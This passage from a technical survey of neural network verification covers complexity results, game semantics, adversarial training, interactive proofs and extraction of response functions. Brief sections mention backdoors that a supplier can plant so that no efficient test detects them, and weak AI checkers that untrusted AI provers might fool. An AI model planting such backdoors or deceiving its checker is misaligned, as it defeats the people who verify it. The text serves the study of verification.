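Froese, Grillo and colleagues also give evidence that the exponent must grow with the number of inputs. Their claim that listing the regions is essentially optimal relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis in October 2026.

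The claim of optimality is therefore no longer supported, and faster algorithms for networks with few inputs may exist. The NP-hardness results are unaffected. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the refutation does not prove that P equals NP or provide a practical shortcut for every difficult problem.

### Do worst cases matter?

Engineers may object that deployed networks aren't built from logic puzzles, as the hard examples are. Those examples might rely on exact coincidences among the weights, which the randomness of training would destroy. The simplex method is a precedent. It takes exponential time on some contrived linear programs, but Spielman and Teng showed in 2004 that slight random changes to a program's numbers make the method's expected running time polynomial.

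In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) lets an adversary choose a network with weights between −1 and 1, then adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 to every weight and bias. The paper proves that no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on all such networks, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly with a small chance of error.

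The proof uses formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses violated by every assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard. For each formula, a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause has a maximum output equal to one third of the largest number of clauses that a single assignment can satisfy.

With 6,000 clauses, the maximum is 2,000 for a satisfiable formula and at most 1,800 for a contradictory one, so a threshold of 1,900 leaves a margin of at least 100 on either side. The noise shifts the output by at most about 54 on average. Both the margin and the limit on the noise grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the noise almost never changes the answer.

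The size of the gap is essential. Soltanalian also computed how much noise a simple sufficient test could tolerate when the formula's contradictions were spread through the network and when they were confined to one place. As the network grew from one block of clauses to 128, the tolerated noise stayed near 0.0011 for spread-out contradictions but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 for a single contradiction. Noise can therefore erase some hard examples, but not all.

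This refutes the idea that noise alone makes verification easy, but it does not show that trained networks are hard to verify, because the adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added. Soltanalian notes that fast algorithms may exist for networks with few unstable units or with large margins produced by training. If only 20 units are unstable, there are at most about a million cases to check, whatever the network's size. Worst-case theory also does not explain why α,β-CROWN settled every claim about the largest network in the 2026 competition but did not settle many claims about much smaller transformers.

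Worst cases matter more when a network's supplier has a reason to prevent verification. The ReluSplitter benchmark shows that one can add unstable units to a network without changing its function. Wurm also cites a 2022 proof by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects. Success in verifying ordinary trained networks gives little assurance about a network designed to resist checking.

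## Robustness as a game between two players

Any claim built from "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃) can be read as a game between a claimant, who defends the claim, and a challenger, who attacks it. The players go through the quantifiers from left to right. The challenger chooses a value for each ∀ and the claimant chooses one for each ∃. Once every variable has a value, the claimant wins if the remaining condition is true. The claim is true exactly when the claimant has a winning strategy, a rule for choosing values that wins whatever the challenger chooses.

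According to *Logic and Games* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (Hodges and Väänänen 2024), Leon Henkin proposed the idea in the late 1950s to make sense of infinitely long sentences, and Jaakko Hintikka soon extended it to the words "and", "or" and "not". The challenger picks which half of an "and" to test, the claimant picks which half of an "or" to defend, and the players swap roles at a "not".

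In the game for local robustness, the challenger picks an input x in the box and the claimant has no move. Other claims give the claimant a move, and the order of moves can then decide who wins. In the earlier example of numbers labelled by their sign, the claimant tries to change a number's label by shifting it. The claimant wins if the challenger names the number first, but loses if the claimant has to choose the shift first.

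These games end after a fixed number of moves, and each player sees all the earlier ones, so one of the two players always has a winning strategy. If the claim is false, that player is the challenger. For local robustness, the challenger's winning strategy is a counterexample. For a ∀∃ claim, it is a value for which no reply works, which is harder to check.

*Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (Correnson, Nießen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a vote-counting program. For every sequence of votes, there should be another that swaps the two candidates' totals. A bug sets B's total to A's total plus one whenever B receives a vote. Two votes for A then make the totals 2–0, but two votes for B make them only 0–1. Refuting this property requires both the sequence with two votes for A and a proof that no other sequence produces 0–2.

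### What a player knows when moving

A formula lets the claimant's choice depend on every value chosen earlier, but a real system may not have access to all of them. When moves are hidden, it is possible that neither player has a winning strategy. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the challenger secretly chooses 0 or 1 and the claimant has to name the same number. Neither can be sure of winning, because the claimant has to guess and could be right or wrong.

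Sensor errors can hide information in the same way. Suppose a car is at position p, its sensor is wrong by at most 0.25, and a correction v should return it exactly to the centre of the road. The claim "for every position and every sensor error, there exists a v with p + v = 0" is true, because v = −p works. But a network that receives only the sensor reading cannot compute this v, because positions 0.25 and −0.25 can both produce a reading of 0 and need different corrections. Daggitt and colleagues avoid this problem by writing the car's safety condition in terms of the readings.

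Future events are hidden too. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) studies claims about systems that run forever. In one example, a system turns a signal on or off at each step. The claim is that for every run there is a second run whose signal infinitely often matches the first run's signal at the next step. This is true because the second run can be the first run shifted one step earlier.

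If the players build the two runs one step at a time, the claimant has to match a signal that the challenger has not yet chosen, and the challenger can always choose the opposite. So no strategy without foresight wins, even though the claim is true. A claim that some sequence of corrections exists for every sequence of gusts has the same weakness, because it allows a correction to depend on later gusts. Proving it does not guarantee that any controller can produce those corrections.

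Too much information causes the opposite error, letting the claimant win when the claim is false. For example, the claim that some run's third signal equals the second signal of every other run is false, because the other runs can differ in their second signal. But if the players build the runs together, the claimant sees the challenger's second signal before choosing its own third signal, so it wins.

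Beutner and Finkbeiner correct this by giving each run its own player, who sees only the runs earlier in the quantifier prefix. If the players for the ∃ runs can win together, the claim is true, whatever the order of its quantifiers. The converse also holds for ∃∀ claims. One can therefore settle a ∀∃ claim by solving the game for its negation, although games with hidden information are harder to solve.

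Another remedy is to give the claimant a prophecy, which is advance knowledge of whether a particular statement about the future will be true. In the signal-matching example, the claimant only needs to know the challenger's next signal. Beutner and Finkbeiner also point out that a winning strategy can serve as a certificate, since checking a strategy is often easier than finding one. Their method applies to systems with finitely many states, so a network with real-valued inputs would first need a finite model.

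### A verifier based on a game

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) turns the search for adversarial examples into a game. Its tool, DeepGame, divides an image's pixels into separate groups called features, such as the sky or a cat. One player picks a feature, and the other raises or lowers one value in it by a fixed step τ. They repeat this on the altered image until the network changes its label or the image leaves the region under study. The score is the distance between the original image and the final one.

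The player who changes pixels always wants a low score. If the player who picks features also wants a low score, the two act as a single challenger to find the maximum safe radius, which is the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the feature player wants a high score, the game measures feature robustness, which is how far an attack can be held off by restricting the features it may change. The feature player is then the claimant, and the quantifier prefix is ∃∀∃∀ and so on.

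The altered example network, with the constant 0.75, shows how the cooperative and competitive games differ. It fails when z = x₁ + x₂ is between 0.75 and 1.25, counting ties as failures. Each coordinate is a feature, τ = 0.25, and distance is the largest change in either coordinate. Starting from (0, 0), cooperating players can reach (0.25, 0.5) in three moves, for a score of 0.5. In the competitive game, the feature player keeps picking x₁, so the other player has to go to (0.75, 0), for a score of 0.75.

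The true safe radius is 0.375, at the point (0.375, 0.375), which the players cannot reach in steps of 0.25. Wu and colleagues limit this error with a Lipschitz bound L on how fast one class's lead over another can change. Every input in the region is within a distance r of a grid point, where r = τ/2 for the largest-change distance and r = τ√n/2 for Euclidean distance with n inputs.

If a correctly labelled grid point has a margin of at least L·r, no input within r of it can have a different winner. When this holds for every correctly labelled grid point in the region, the true safe radius is at most r below the grid's answer. In the example, L = 2 and r = 0.125, so L·r = 0.25, and every correctly labelled grid point has a margin of at least 0.25. The grid's answer is 0.5, so the safe radius is at least 0.375, which is its exact value.

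The condition is much harder to satisfy for images. With Euclidean distance and more than four inputs, it cannot hold if any grid point in the region is mislabelled. Some correctly labelled point must then be one step from a mislabelled one, so its lead is at most L·τ, but the condition requires a lead of L·τ√n/2, which is larger when the number of inputs, n, exceeds 4. For images, the theorem can be used to confirm that a region is safe, but not to determine how close the grid's answer is to the nearest adversarial example.

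A finer grid allows the method to prove a larger radius safe, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. DeepGame therefore searches only part of the game tree and computes bounds from both sides:

- For an upper bound, Monte Carlo tree search plays many random games and concentrates on promising moves. The nearest adversarial example it finds limits the maximum safe radius.
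- For a lower bound in the cooperative game, A* search ranks positions by the distance covered so far plus the least distance that could still change the label, which is the current lead divided by L. It raises the bound as it finishes exploring each distance without finding an adversarial example.
- For a lower bound in the competitive game, alpha-beta pruning, long used in chess programs, skips branches that cannot affect the result.

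The bounds were often far apart. For one image of a handwritten 4, the Euclidean safe radius was somewhere between 0.012 and 2.84. For a photograph of a ship divided into ten features, an attacker could succeed in any feature at distances above 1.75, while at least one feature was robust at 0.48.

DeepGame was more successful as an attack. On MNIST it changed the label by altering 6.11 pixels on average, compared with 7.07 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, and took about four seconds per image. Wu and colleagues also tested a traffic-light classifier that had won a public competition. Altering an average of 4.85 of its 37,632 input values changed the label. In one photograph, altering a single pixel made it classify a red light as green with 90% confidence.

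Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which combine linear bounds with branch and bound, have since taken over this work. Wu and colleagues argued that their method could keep improving its bounds, while CROWN's were fixed once computed. Branch and bound removed that advantage by splitting the problem into cases and tightening CROWN's bounds in each. Unlike DeepGame, these verifiers need access to the network's weights, but they can rule out adversarial examples across a whole region at once instead of checking its grid points.

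### Training as a game

Adversarial training is also a game, but it is not about whether a claim is true. The defender chooses the network's weights θ, and the attacker chooses a perturbation η for each training example:

minimise over θ the average of: max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + η), y).

The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Because the score is an average over the data, a good score for the defender does not prove robustness at any particular input.

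*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) defines a pure Nash equilibrium of this game as a classifier and an attack that are each optimal against the other. A pure equilibrium need not exist. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) uses an example to show how randomness can help. Half of the data points are at 0 and labeled negative. A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, all labeled positive. The attacker can move each point by up to 1.

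The defender has two classifiers, one that outputs "positive" only below −1/2 and one that does so only above 1/2. Against either one, the attacker can cause an error on every point. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, the attacker has to guess which way to move the points at 0, and the expected error falls to 3/4. If the attacker always moves those points to 1, the defender can switch to the first classifier and reduce the error to 1/2. The attacker should therefore toss a coin as well, and then neither player gains by changing strategy.

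A classifier that always answers "positive" is a better defence here than the coin toss, because its error is only 1/2 whatever the attacker does. The equilibrium exists only because the example limits the defender to two classifiers.

Meunier and colleagues prove that if both players can randomise, and the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition, the lowest expected error is the same whichever player commits first. The game therefore always has approximate equilibria under these conditions. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) notes, however, that some general algorithms for finding them have to store every strategy either player has used, which is impractical for all but small data sets.

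The result also applies when the attacker first commits to a way of altering the data and the defender then chooses the best classifier for the altered data. Moving second helps against a predictable attacker, as when the error fell from 3/4 to 1/2, but it gives almost no advantage over the best randomised defence when the attacker randomises optimally.

A defender who uses a program to clean each incoming image before classifying it still moves first, because the defender chose the cleaning procedure in advance. An attacker who knows the procedure can treat the cleaner and the network as one larger classifier and attack that. The defender moves second only by learning how the attacker operates and changing the procedure in response, for instance by retraining.

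### Why the attacker may need a different goal

Classification error is hard to optimise because it jumps between 0 and 1, so it gives no useful gradient. In practice, both players use a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue that this substitute suits the defender but not the attacker. The loss is an upper bound on the error, so the defender limits the error by lowering the loss, but the attacker can raise it without causing a misclassification.

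Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can produce one of two results. In the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, eight others 0.10 and one 0.09, so the label is still right and the loss is 2.21. In the second, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one other class 0.51, so the label is wrong but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises the loss picks the first result and misses the adversarial example.

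Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker minimise the margin, the same quantity that verifiers bound. Their attack, BETA, targets each wrong class separately and keeps the perturbation that gives the lowest margin. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the resulting images, so the players have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum. This is true only of the smooth version used in training, because the original game over classification errors is still zero-sum.

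On nine robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, the robust accuracy measured with BETA was within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's, and BETA took fewer steps. Training with BETA also prevented a late drop in robustness. Under a 40-step attack, the accuracy of a conventionally trained network fell from 45.91% at its best point to 39.45% at the end of training, while that of a BETA-trained network fell only from 45.22% to 45.00%. Since the best points are nearly equal, BETA made training more stable but did not clearly raise peak robustness. As with any attack, these figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

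### Convincing a weak checker

Unless NP equals co-NP, some true robustness claims have no short certificate. A powerful but untrusted prover can still convince a checker with little computing power that these claims are true by answering its questions. In this exchange, called an interactive proof, the checker asks random questions and then accepts or rejects the claim. It must accept a true claim with high probability when the prover is honest, and reject a false one with high probability whatever the prover does. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) recall in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that such proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, which includes all of co-NP.

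The sum-check protocol is a standard method for checking claims that a logical formula is unsatisfiable. The formula from the previous section, "(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b)", is true only when a = b = 1. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that it is unsatisfiable.

1. The checker turns the formula into a polynomial P(a, b) that is 1 for a satisfying assignment of 0s and 1s and 0 for any other. For example, "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), and the clauses are multiplied together. The prover's claim is now that the four values of P add up to 0.
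2. The checker asks for the polynomial g(a) = P(a, 0) + P(a, 1) and confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 0. The true g gives 1, so the prover has to send a false one.
3. The checker picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify the value of g(r) in the same way, now with b as the variable. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so the false g is almost certainly wrong at r. The prover then has another false claim to defend.
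4. The checker picks a second random number s and calculates P(r, s) itself, which exposes the lie.

If r and s each come from a million possible values, and all arithmetic is done modulo a prime, the prover escapes detection with probability at most six in a million. There is one round per variable, although each added variable doubles the number of assignments. A program can translate any local robustness claim about a ReLU network into a claim of this kind, so the method applies to those claims too. However, known provers can still need exponential time.

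Hammond and Adam-Day train neural networks to play both roles. They prove that the approximate equilibria of the game are exactly the valid interactive proofs if training minimises the worst-case error and the checker commits to its strategy first. Their training did not fully meet these conditions because it mostly reduced average error, which is much easier to optimise than worst-case error.

In Hammond and Adam-Day's first experiment, the checker had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points had the same structure. They limited the checker's network so that it could not solve the task alone. When it could question one prover over several rounds, it learned to recognise matching pairs almost perfectly. A version with a single message from the prover did not help, and neither did two versions with two provers.

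In the second experiment, GPT-4o was the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the checker for Python programs, some of which contained a small planted bug. All the protocols improved on a checker trained alone, and the best two raised accuracy by around 11%. But when Hammond and Adam-Day changed the training method to stop the checker from rejecting too many programs, the checker trained alone also became much more accurate. Part of the original gain may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

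Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the method should not yet be seen as guaranteeing safety. A valid proof system has to resist every possible prover, but the experiments tested the checker only against provers trained alongside it.

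## Response functions and how they are extracted

A response function is the claimant's winning strategy, written as a function from the challenger's moves to replies. A claim has a response function only if a "there exists" follows a "for all", because only then does the claimant reply to the challenger. The basic robustness claim has no "there exists", so it has no response function. Recoverability has one, which takes a disturbance and returns a correction. "Robust nowhere" also has the required form, since it claims that every image has a perturbation that changes its label. An attack that never failed would be a response function for that claim, because it would return such a perturbation for any image.

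Logicians call the claimant's response functions Skolem functions, after Thoralf Skolem, who introduced them in the 1920s. If a claim is false, the challenger has a winning strategy, which consists of Herbrand functions. For example, it is false that a single shift of at most 1.5 changes the sign of every number from −1 to 1. The challenger can answer a negative shift with −1 and any other shift with 1, and the sign stays the same. When local robustness fails, the Herbrand function is the counterexample.

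### A claim with many responses

The example network's margin is m = 1.25 − h₁ + 2·h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(z), h₂ = ReLU(z − 1) and z = x₁ + x₂. Consider the claim

∀x₁ in [0, 1] ∃x₂ in [0, 1]: m ≤ 0.5.

It means that whoever controls x₂ can push the margin down to 0.5 or less, whatever x₁ is. The margin is at most 0.5 exactly when z lies between 0.75 and 1.25, so x₂ must lie between 0.75 − x₁ and 1.25 − x₁. Two of the winning responses are:

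- x₂ = 1 − x₁, which keeps z at 1 and the margin at 0.25.
- x₂ = 0.75 if x₁ ≤ 0.5, and x₂ = 0.25 otherwise.

No constant reply works for every x₁, because the reply must be at least 0.75 when x₁ = 0 and at most 0.25 when x₁ = 1. Swapping the quantifiers therefore makes the claim false.

To check a response, one substitutes it into the claim. Replacing x₂ with 1 − x₁ leaves "for every x₁ in [0, 1], m(x₁, 1 − x₁) ≤ 0.5". The new claim has only a ∀, so an ordinary verifier can check it. Finding a response can be much harder than checking one.

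The number of responses can be very large even when every variable is true or false. Chede, Chew and colleagues (2026) count winning strategies by working backwards from the end of the game. They add the counts for the two options at each of the claimant's moves, because a strategy uses only one of them, and multiply the counts at each of the challenger's moves, because a strategy must include a plan for both.

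If the challenger sets five true-or-false variables and either of two replies always wins, there are 2^32 winning strategies, or about 4.3 billion, because each of the 32 situations allows two replies. An extraction method returns one of them, and which one depends on the method and the proof it starts from.

### Reading replies off a refutation

The theory of extraction is most developed for quantified Boolean formulas, in which every variable is true or false and is quantified by ∀ or ∃. Much of it concerns refutations, which are proofs that a formula is false, so the extracted replies are the challenger's. The results also apply to true formulas, because negating a formula swaps the two players.

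Merge resolution, a proof system that Chede and Shukla (2021), in *QRAT Polynomially Simulates Merge Resolution*, describe, builds the replies during the refutation. Each line contains a clause with only ∃ variables, together with a partial strategy for each ∀ variable. A small false formula shows how it works:

∃x ∀u: (x or u) and (not x or not u).

The formula claims that some x differs from every u. The refutation has three lines:

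1. From "x or u", the system records the clause "x" and the reply u = 0. If x is 0, this reply makes the original clause false.
2. From "not x or not u", it records "not x" and the reply u = 1.
3. Since x and "not x" cannot both be true, combining the two lines gives the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. The system merges the replies into "if x = 0, use the reply from line 1, otherwise use the reply from line 2".

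The empty clause completes the refutation. The reply attached to it, u = x, is the challenger's winning strategy and also the response function for the negated formula, "for every x there exists a u equal to x".

The system may merge two different replies only if x comes before u in the quantifier prefix. Otherwise, the player who chooses u has not yet seen x and cannot base the choice on it, so the two lines must already contain the same reply for u, or one of them must have none.

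Each line adds at most one node to the reply for each variable. A refutation with 1,000 lines therefore gives replies of at most 1,000 nodes each, and extracting one takes time proportional to the length of the refutation. It also follows that if every winning strategy for some variable needs more than a million nodes, every merge resolution refutation has at least a million lines. Chede and Shukla note that every proof system with efficient extraction needs long proofs for formulas whose strategies are hard to compute.

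Other systems extract replies during play. Beyersdorff, Blinkhorn and Hinde (2017), in *Size, Cost, and Capacity*, describe a method that works in rounds. It inserts the ∃ player's move into the refutation, simplifies the result, takes the ∀ player's reply from one of the lines, and repeats this for the next round. From this they derive a limit on proof size:

size ≥ cost / capacity.

The cost is the number of different replies that every winning strategy must contain for some block of ∀ variables. The capacity is the largest number of different replies that a single line can supply.

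This limit applies to the equality formulas, in which the only winning strategy is to copy the opponent's n moves. There are 2^n possible sequences of moves, and each needs its own reply. In QU-resolution, a system closely related to the way many solvers work, the capacity is 1, so a refutation for n = 30 needs over a billion lines. Copying is still a very simple strategy, so a long proof does not imply a complicated response. A stronger proof system refutes the same formulas in a number of steps proportional to n.

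### Extraction in practice

*The QBF Gallery* (Lonsing, Seidl and Van Gelder, 2015) reports a 2013 evaluation of solvers for quantified Boolean formulas, which measured how often extraction succeeds. The evaluation used 345 formulas from a public library. It allowed ten minutes and 3 GB of memory for solving each formula, and the same again for extracting and checking a certificate, here a set of Skolem or Herbrand functions. The check substitutes these functions into the formula.

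The solver DepQBF solved 91 of the formulas. Two tools, QBFcert and ResQu, certified 67 and 63 of these. Between them they certified 71, so 20 solved formulas had no checked response.

Proof size was one of the main obstacles. The median proof had 2,439 steps, but the average was 197,472 and the longest had over 4.6 million. The largest proof file was 1.7 GB. Another solver, Squolem, constructs the functions directly instead of extracting them from a proof. It solved only 38 formulas, but all 38 certificates passed the check.

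Producing certificates also restricts how a solver can work. Hecking-Harbusch and Tentrup (2016), in *Solving QBF by Abstraction*, report that in the 2016 solver competition the best certifying solver solved fewer than half as many formulas as the best solver without certificates. They attribute such losses to optimisations and preprocessing that certifying solvers cannot use. Preprocessing simplifies a formula before the main search and can sometimes solve it outright. In the QBF Gallery, a chain of four preprocessors alone solved 111 of the same 345 formulas, though with longer time limits.

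Solvers can avoid this penalty. Hecking-Harbusch and Tentrup designed their solver, QuAbS, to produce certificates from the start, and it won the 2018 competition. The QRAT proof format also covers preprocessing steps. Chede and Shukla proved that QRAT can reproduce every merge resolution refutation with at most polynomial growth in size, which makes it a candidate for a common format.

### Functional synthesis

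Functional synthesis computes a response directly from a specification, without a proof that a valid reply always exists. The response only has to be correct for inputs that have a valid reply. For example, a specification might take a number and require two factors greater than 1. Prime numbers have no valid reply, so the response can return anything for them. This example also suggests why synthesis can be hard, since the response has to factor every composite number of a given length, while the specification only multiplies two numbers and compares the result.

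*Skolem Functions for Factored Formulas* (John, Shah and colleagues, 2015) states that, for a single true-or-false output, a response is correct if it returns 1 wherever only 1 works and 0 wherever only 0 works. Where both values work, or neither does, it can return either. Returning 1 exactly when 1 works is therefore always correct. With many outputs, each choice affects the others, and the formulas for this rule can become very large.

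John and colleagues therefore guess a response and repair it:

1. Build simple candidate functions from separate parts of the specification.
2. Use a SAT solver, a program that looks for assignments satisfying a logical formula, to find an input on which the candidates fail although some other reply works.
3. If there is no such input, the response is correct. Otherwise, use the failure to correct the candidates and go back to step 2.

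*What's hard about Boolean Functional Synthesis?* (Akshay, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) uses cliques, groups of people who all know one another, to show that some response functions are probably very large. The input describes who knows whom and gives a number k, and the output must name a clique of k people. Given a response function, one can find out whether such a clique exists by computing the output and checking it. Small circuits for every response function would therefore give small circuits for an NP-complete problem, which most specialists consider impossible because the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

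Akshay and colleagues also proved that some responses must be exponentially large if a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. Самойлова reports that the hypothesis itself is false, which would make the stronger form false too. The weaker result, that some responses grow faster than any polynomial, does not depend on either form.

Practical tools have nevertheless improved quickly. Juba and Meel (2025), in *The Limitations and Power of NP-Oracle-Based Functional Synthesis Techniques*, report that the best tool solved 210 of a standard set of 609 problems in 2016 and 509 in 2023. They also find that some current methods fail even when a small response function exists.

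One example assigns people to a smaller number of boxes, and the response must name a box with at least two people. A small circuit can do this by checking the boxes in order. But a method that derives the response from a resolution proof produces an exponentially large circuit, because resolution needs exponentially long proofs for this kind of problem. Choosing the outputs one at a time can also fail, because an early choice that looks harmless can leave only responses that are very hard to compute.

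Their positive result is that if some correct response uses only k different replies, a randomised algorithm with access to a SAT solver can find a correct response in time polynomial in k and the size of the specification. The algorithm builds a list of replies that each work for many of the remaining inputs. The resulting response returns the first reply on the list that works for the given input.

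The two-case rule for the example network has this form, with 0.75 and 0.25 as its list. The rule x₂ = 1 − x₁ uses infinitely many replies for the same claim. Copying n true-or-false moves is a trivial response, but it needs 2^n different replies, so the result gives no useful time limit for it. Juba and Meel leave open whether practical specifications usually need few replies.

### Extraction region by region

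Robustness claims usually concern real numbers instead of true-or-false values. For linear constraints on real numbers, the tool AE-VAL extracts a response one region of the challenger's moves at a time. *Synthesis from Assume-Guarantee Contracts using Skolemized Proofs of Realizability* (Katis, Fedyukovich and colleagues, 2016) describes the method and extends it to return a single value for each input. AE-VAL searches for a move outside the regions found so far and a reply that works. It then finds a region of moves for which the same constraints on the reply can be met, records the region and the constraints, and repeats the search until the regions cover every move. If it finds a move with no valid reply, the claim is false.

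Within each region, the reply has a lower and an upper limit, and the method returns the midpoint. The same reasoning gives this response for the example:

| Range of x₁ | Limits on x₂ | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.75 − x₁ to 1 | 0.875 − x₁/2 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 − x₁ to 1.25 − x₁ | 1 − x₁ |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 1.25 − x₁ | 0.625 − x₁/2 |

At x₁ = 0, for instance, the reply is 0.875 and the margin is 0.375. Midpoints stay away from the limits, whereas the two-case rule reaches a margin of exactly 0.5 at x₁ = 0.

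Katis and colleagues used this method to generate control software from contracts, which state what a program may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee. Their tool proves that for every valid state and every permitted input, some next state meets the guarantees. It then extracts the response function and runs it in a loop. Each response uses only current and past values, so the program does not depend on future inputs.

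They generated C programs for 58 contracts, including two complex ones for a cruise controller. Most of the programs were smaller than handwritten versions, but five were larger, and the programs for the two most complex models were slower. Some responses could have 10 to 20 branches. The proofs use exact numbers but the C programs round, so a proof may not hold for the generated code, as is also true of a deployed network.

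This kind of extraction also applies in principle to ReLU networks, because a ReLU network is linear within each activation pattern. But a network with 300 hidden units, such as those in ACAS Xu, has up to 2^300 patterns, so its response function could need far more branches than these contracts did.

### Gödel's Dialectica interpretation

Kurt Gödel's Dialectica interpretation, named after the journal in which it appeared in 1958, extracts programs from a much wider range of proofs. It rewrites every formula P in the form

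∃w ∀c: P_D(w, c),

where w is a witness for P, c is a possible counterexample, and P_D contains no quantifiers. Barbarossa and Powell (2026), in *On the Algorithmic Structure of Dialectica Realisers*, state the main theorem. From a proof of P in a standard form of constructive arithmetic, one can extract a program a such that P_D(a, c) holds for every c. If P is a claim of the form "for every x there exists a y", then w is a function from x to y, and the program is a response function.

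The interpretation treats "P implies Q" as a pair of functions, a forward function that turns any witness for P into a witness for Q and a backward function that turns any counterexample to Q into a counterexample to P. The hand proof for the example network shows that the margin is positive for every z from −2 to 2, then uses such an implication to conclude that it is positive for every input in the square. Neither claim has a witness, so there is no forward function. The backward function takes an input (x₁, x₂) with a nonpositive margin and returns z = x₁ + x₂, which would be a counterexample to the claim about z.

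When a proof chains several implications together, the forward functions run first. The backward functions then run in reverse order, using values from the forward pass. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes slopes when training a neural network, follows the same pattern. *An excursion into Dialectica and Differentiation* (Barbarossa, 2024) concludes that the Dialectica interpretation combines steps in the same way as differentiation but is not itself differentiation.

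Barbarossa and Powell present extraction as a set of rules for building programs from proofs. If a proof considers two cases, the program contains an "if" that distinguishes them. If the proof uses induction, the program contains a recursion.

The theorem implies that a proof of local robustness, however long, gives no response function, because a purely universal claim has an empty witness. For the same reason, one can use a verified robustness claim as an axiom in a larger proof and still extract a program from that proof without knowing how the verifier reached its result. For example, a proof that a car can always be steered back to safety could use a verified property of the car's network as an axiom.

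### Training a response and verifying it

Standard network verifiers cannot take a ∀∃ claim as input, so a practical approach is to train a network as the response function instead of extracting one. An engineer then substitutes the network into the claim and runs a verifier on the purely universal claim that remains. Daggitt and colleagues' steering network is one example.

A smaller example is a system whose state x lies between −1 and 1 and should return to 0. Without control, x grows by half at each step. A correction u of size at most 1.2 changes the next state to 1.5x + u. The claim is that some correction always brings the state at least 40% closer to zero:

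∀x ∃u: |1.5x + u| ≤ 0.6·|x|.

Suppose the trained network computes u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x. Substituting −x for u leaves the inequality |0.5x| ≤ 0.6·|x|, which holds for every x. The proof has two cases, one for each sign of x. Because the inequality holds at every step, ten steps reduce the distance to less than 1% of its starting value.

In this example |x| is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and that decreases at every step. For more complicated systems, engineers can train a second network V as the Lyapunov function. The verifier then has to show that V decreases at each step taken from any state in some region. Safety certificates similarly use a function that is negative at every permitted starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and the verifier shows that no step takes the system from a negative value to a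 positive one.

Such claims involve the controller, two copies of V and the equations of motion. VNN-LIB 2.0 can describe these claims because it supports several networks and, according to Ladner and colleagues, nonlinear operations.

The earlier results for Clip-and-Verify on stability and Marabou on control-system safety show that verifiers can already settle some claims of this kind. Those results measure the effort of proving a universal claim once the functions have been trained. They don't include the effort spent on training or on any failed attempts.

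A failed check refutes the trained response but not the original claim. Suppose a small training error makes the controller compute u = 0.02 − x. At x = 0.1 the next state is 0.07, above the limit of 0.06. The original claim is still true, because u = −0.1 works at x = 0.1. The engineer can add x = 0.1 to the training data, retrain the controller and repeat the check, much as functional synthesis repairs a guess.

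The engineer can also weaken the claim. The faulty controller still meets the limit whenever |x| is at least 0.2, and when |x| is smaller, the next state is at most 0.12 from zero. The controller therefore brings the system to within 0.2 of the target and keeps it there, which may be good enough.

Training a response function has an advantage over extracting a Skolem function when some information, such as a sensor error, is hidden from the controller. A network that receives only the sensor readings cannot depend on the hidden information, so the controller can use it unchanged once a verifier has proved the claim. But training can fail even when a response function exists, so repeated failure does not disprove the ∀∃ claim.

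### A proof tree as a map

Local robustness has no response function, but one can interpret a branch-and-bound proof as something similar, a map from each perturbation to the reason it is harmless. Given a perturbation, one follows the forks of the proof tree to a leaf and reads the reason there.

For the example network, the tree splits on the sign of z. The input (0.5, 0.5) leads to the leaf for z ≥ 0, where the inequalities for h₂ give m ≥ 0.25. The input (−1, 0) leads to the leaf for z ≤ 0, where h₁ is zero and m ≥ 1.25.

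This is an interpretation, not part of the robustness claim or of the usual definition of a response function. It becomes exact if one adds a move for the claimant:

∀x ∃i: x belongs to case i, and the calculation at leaf i rules out every counterexample in case i.

In this new game, the challenger names a perturbation and the claimant answers with a leaf of the tree. The tree is a response function, and it resembles the replies in merge resolution, which also use a series of tests to reach an answer.

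The map depends on the proof as well as the network. A verifier that splits on h₂ instead of h₁ divides the same square at z = 1 and produces a map with different reasons. The proof that uses the cutting plane h₁ ≤ (z + 2 + 2·h₂)/3 needs no split, so its map assigns the same reason to every perturbation. Larger networks, such as those in ACAS Xu, usually need many reasons.

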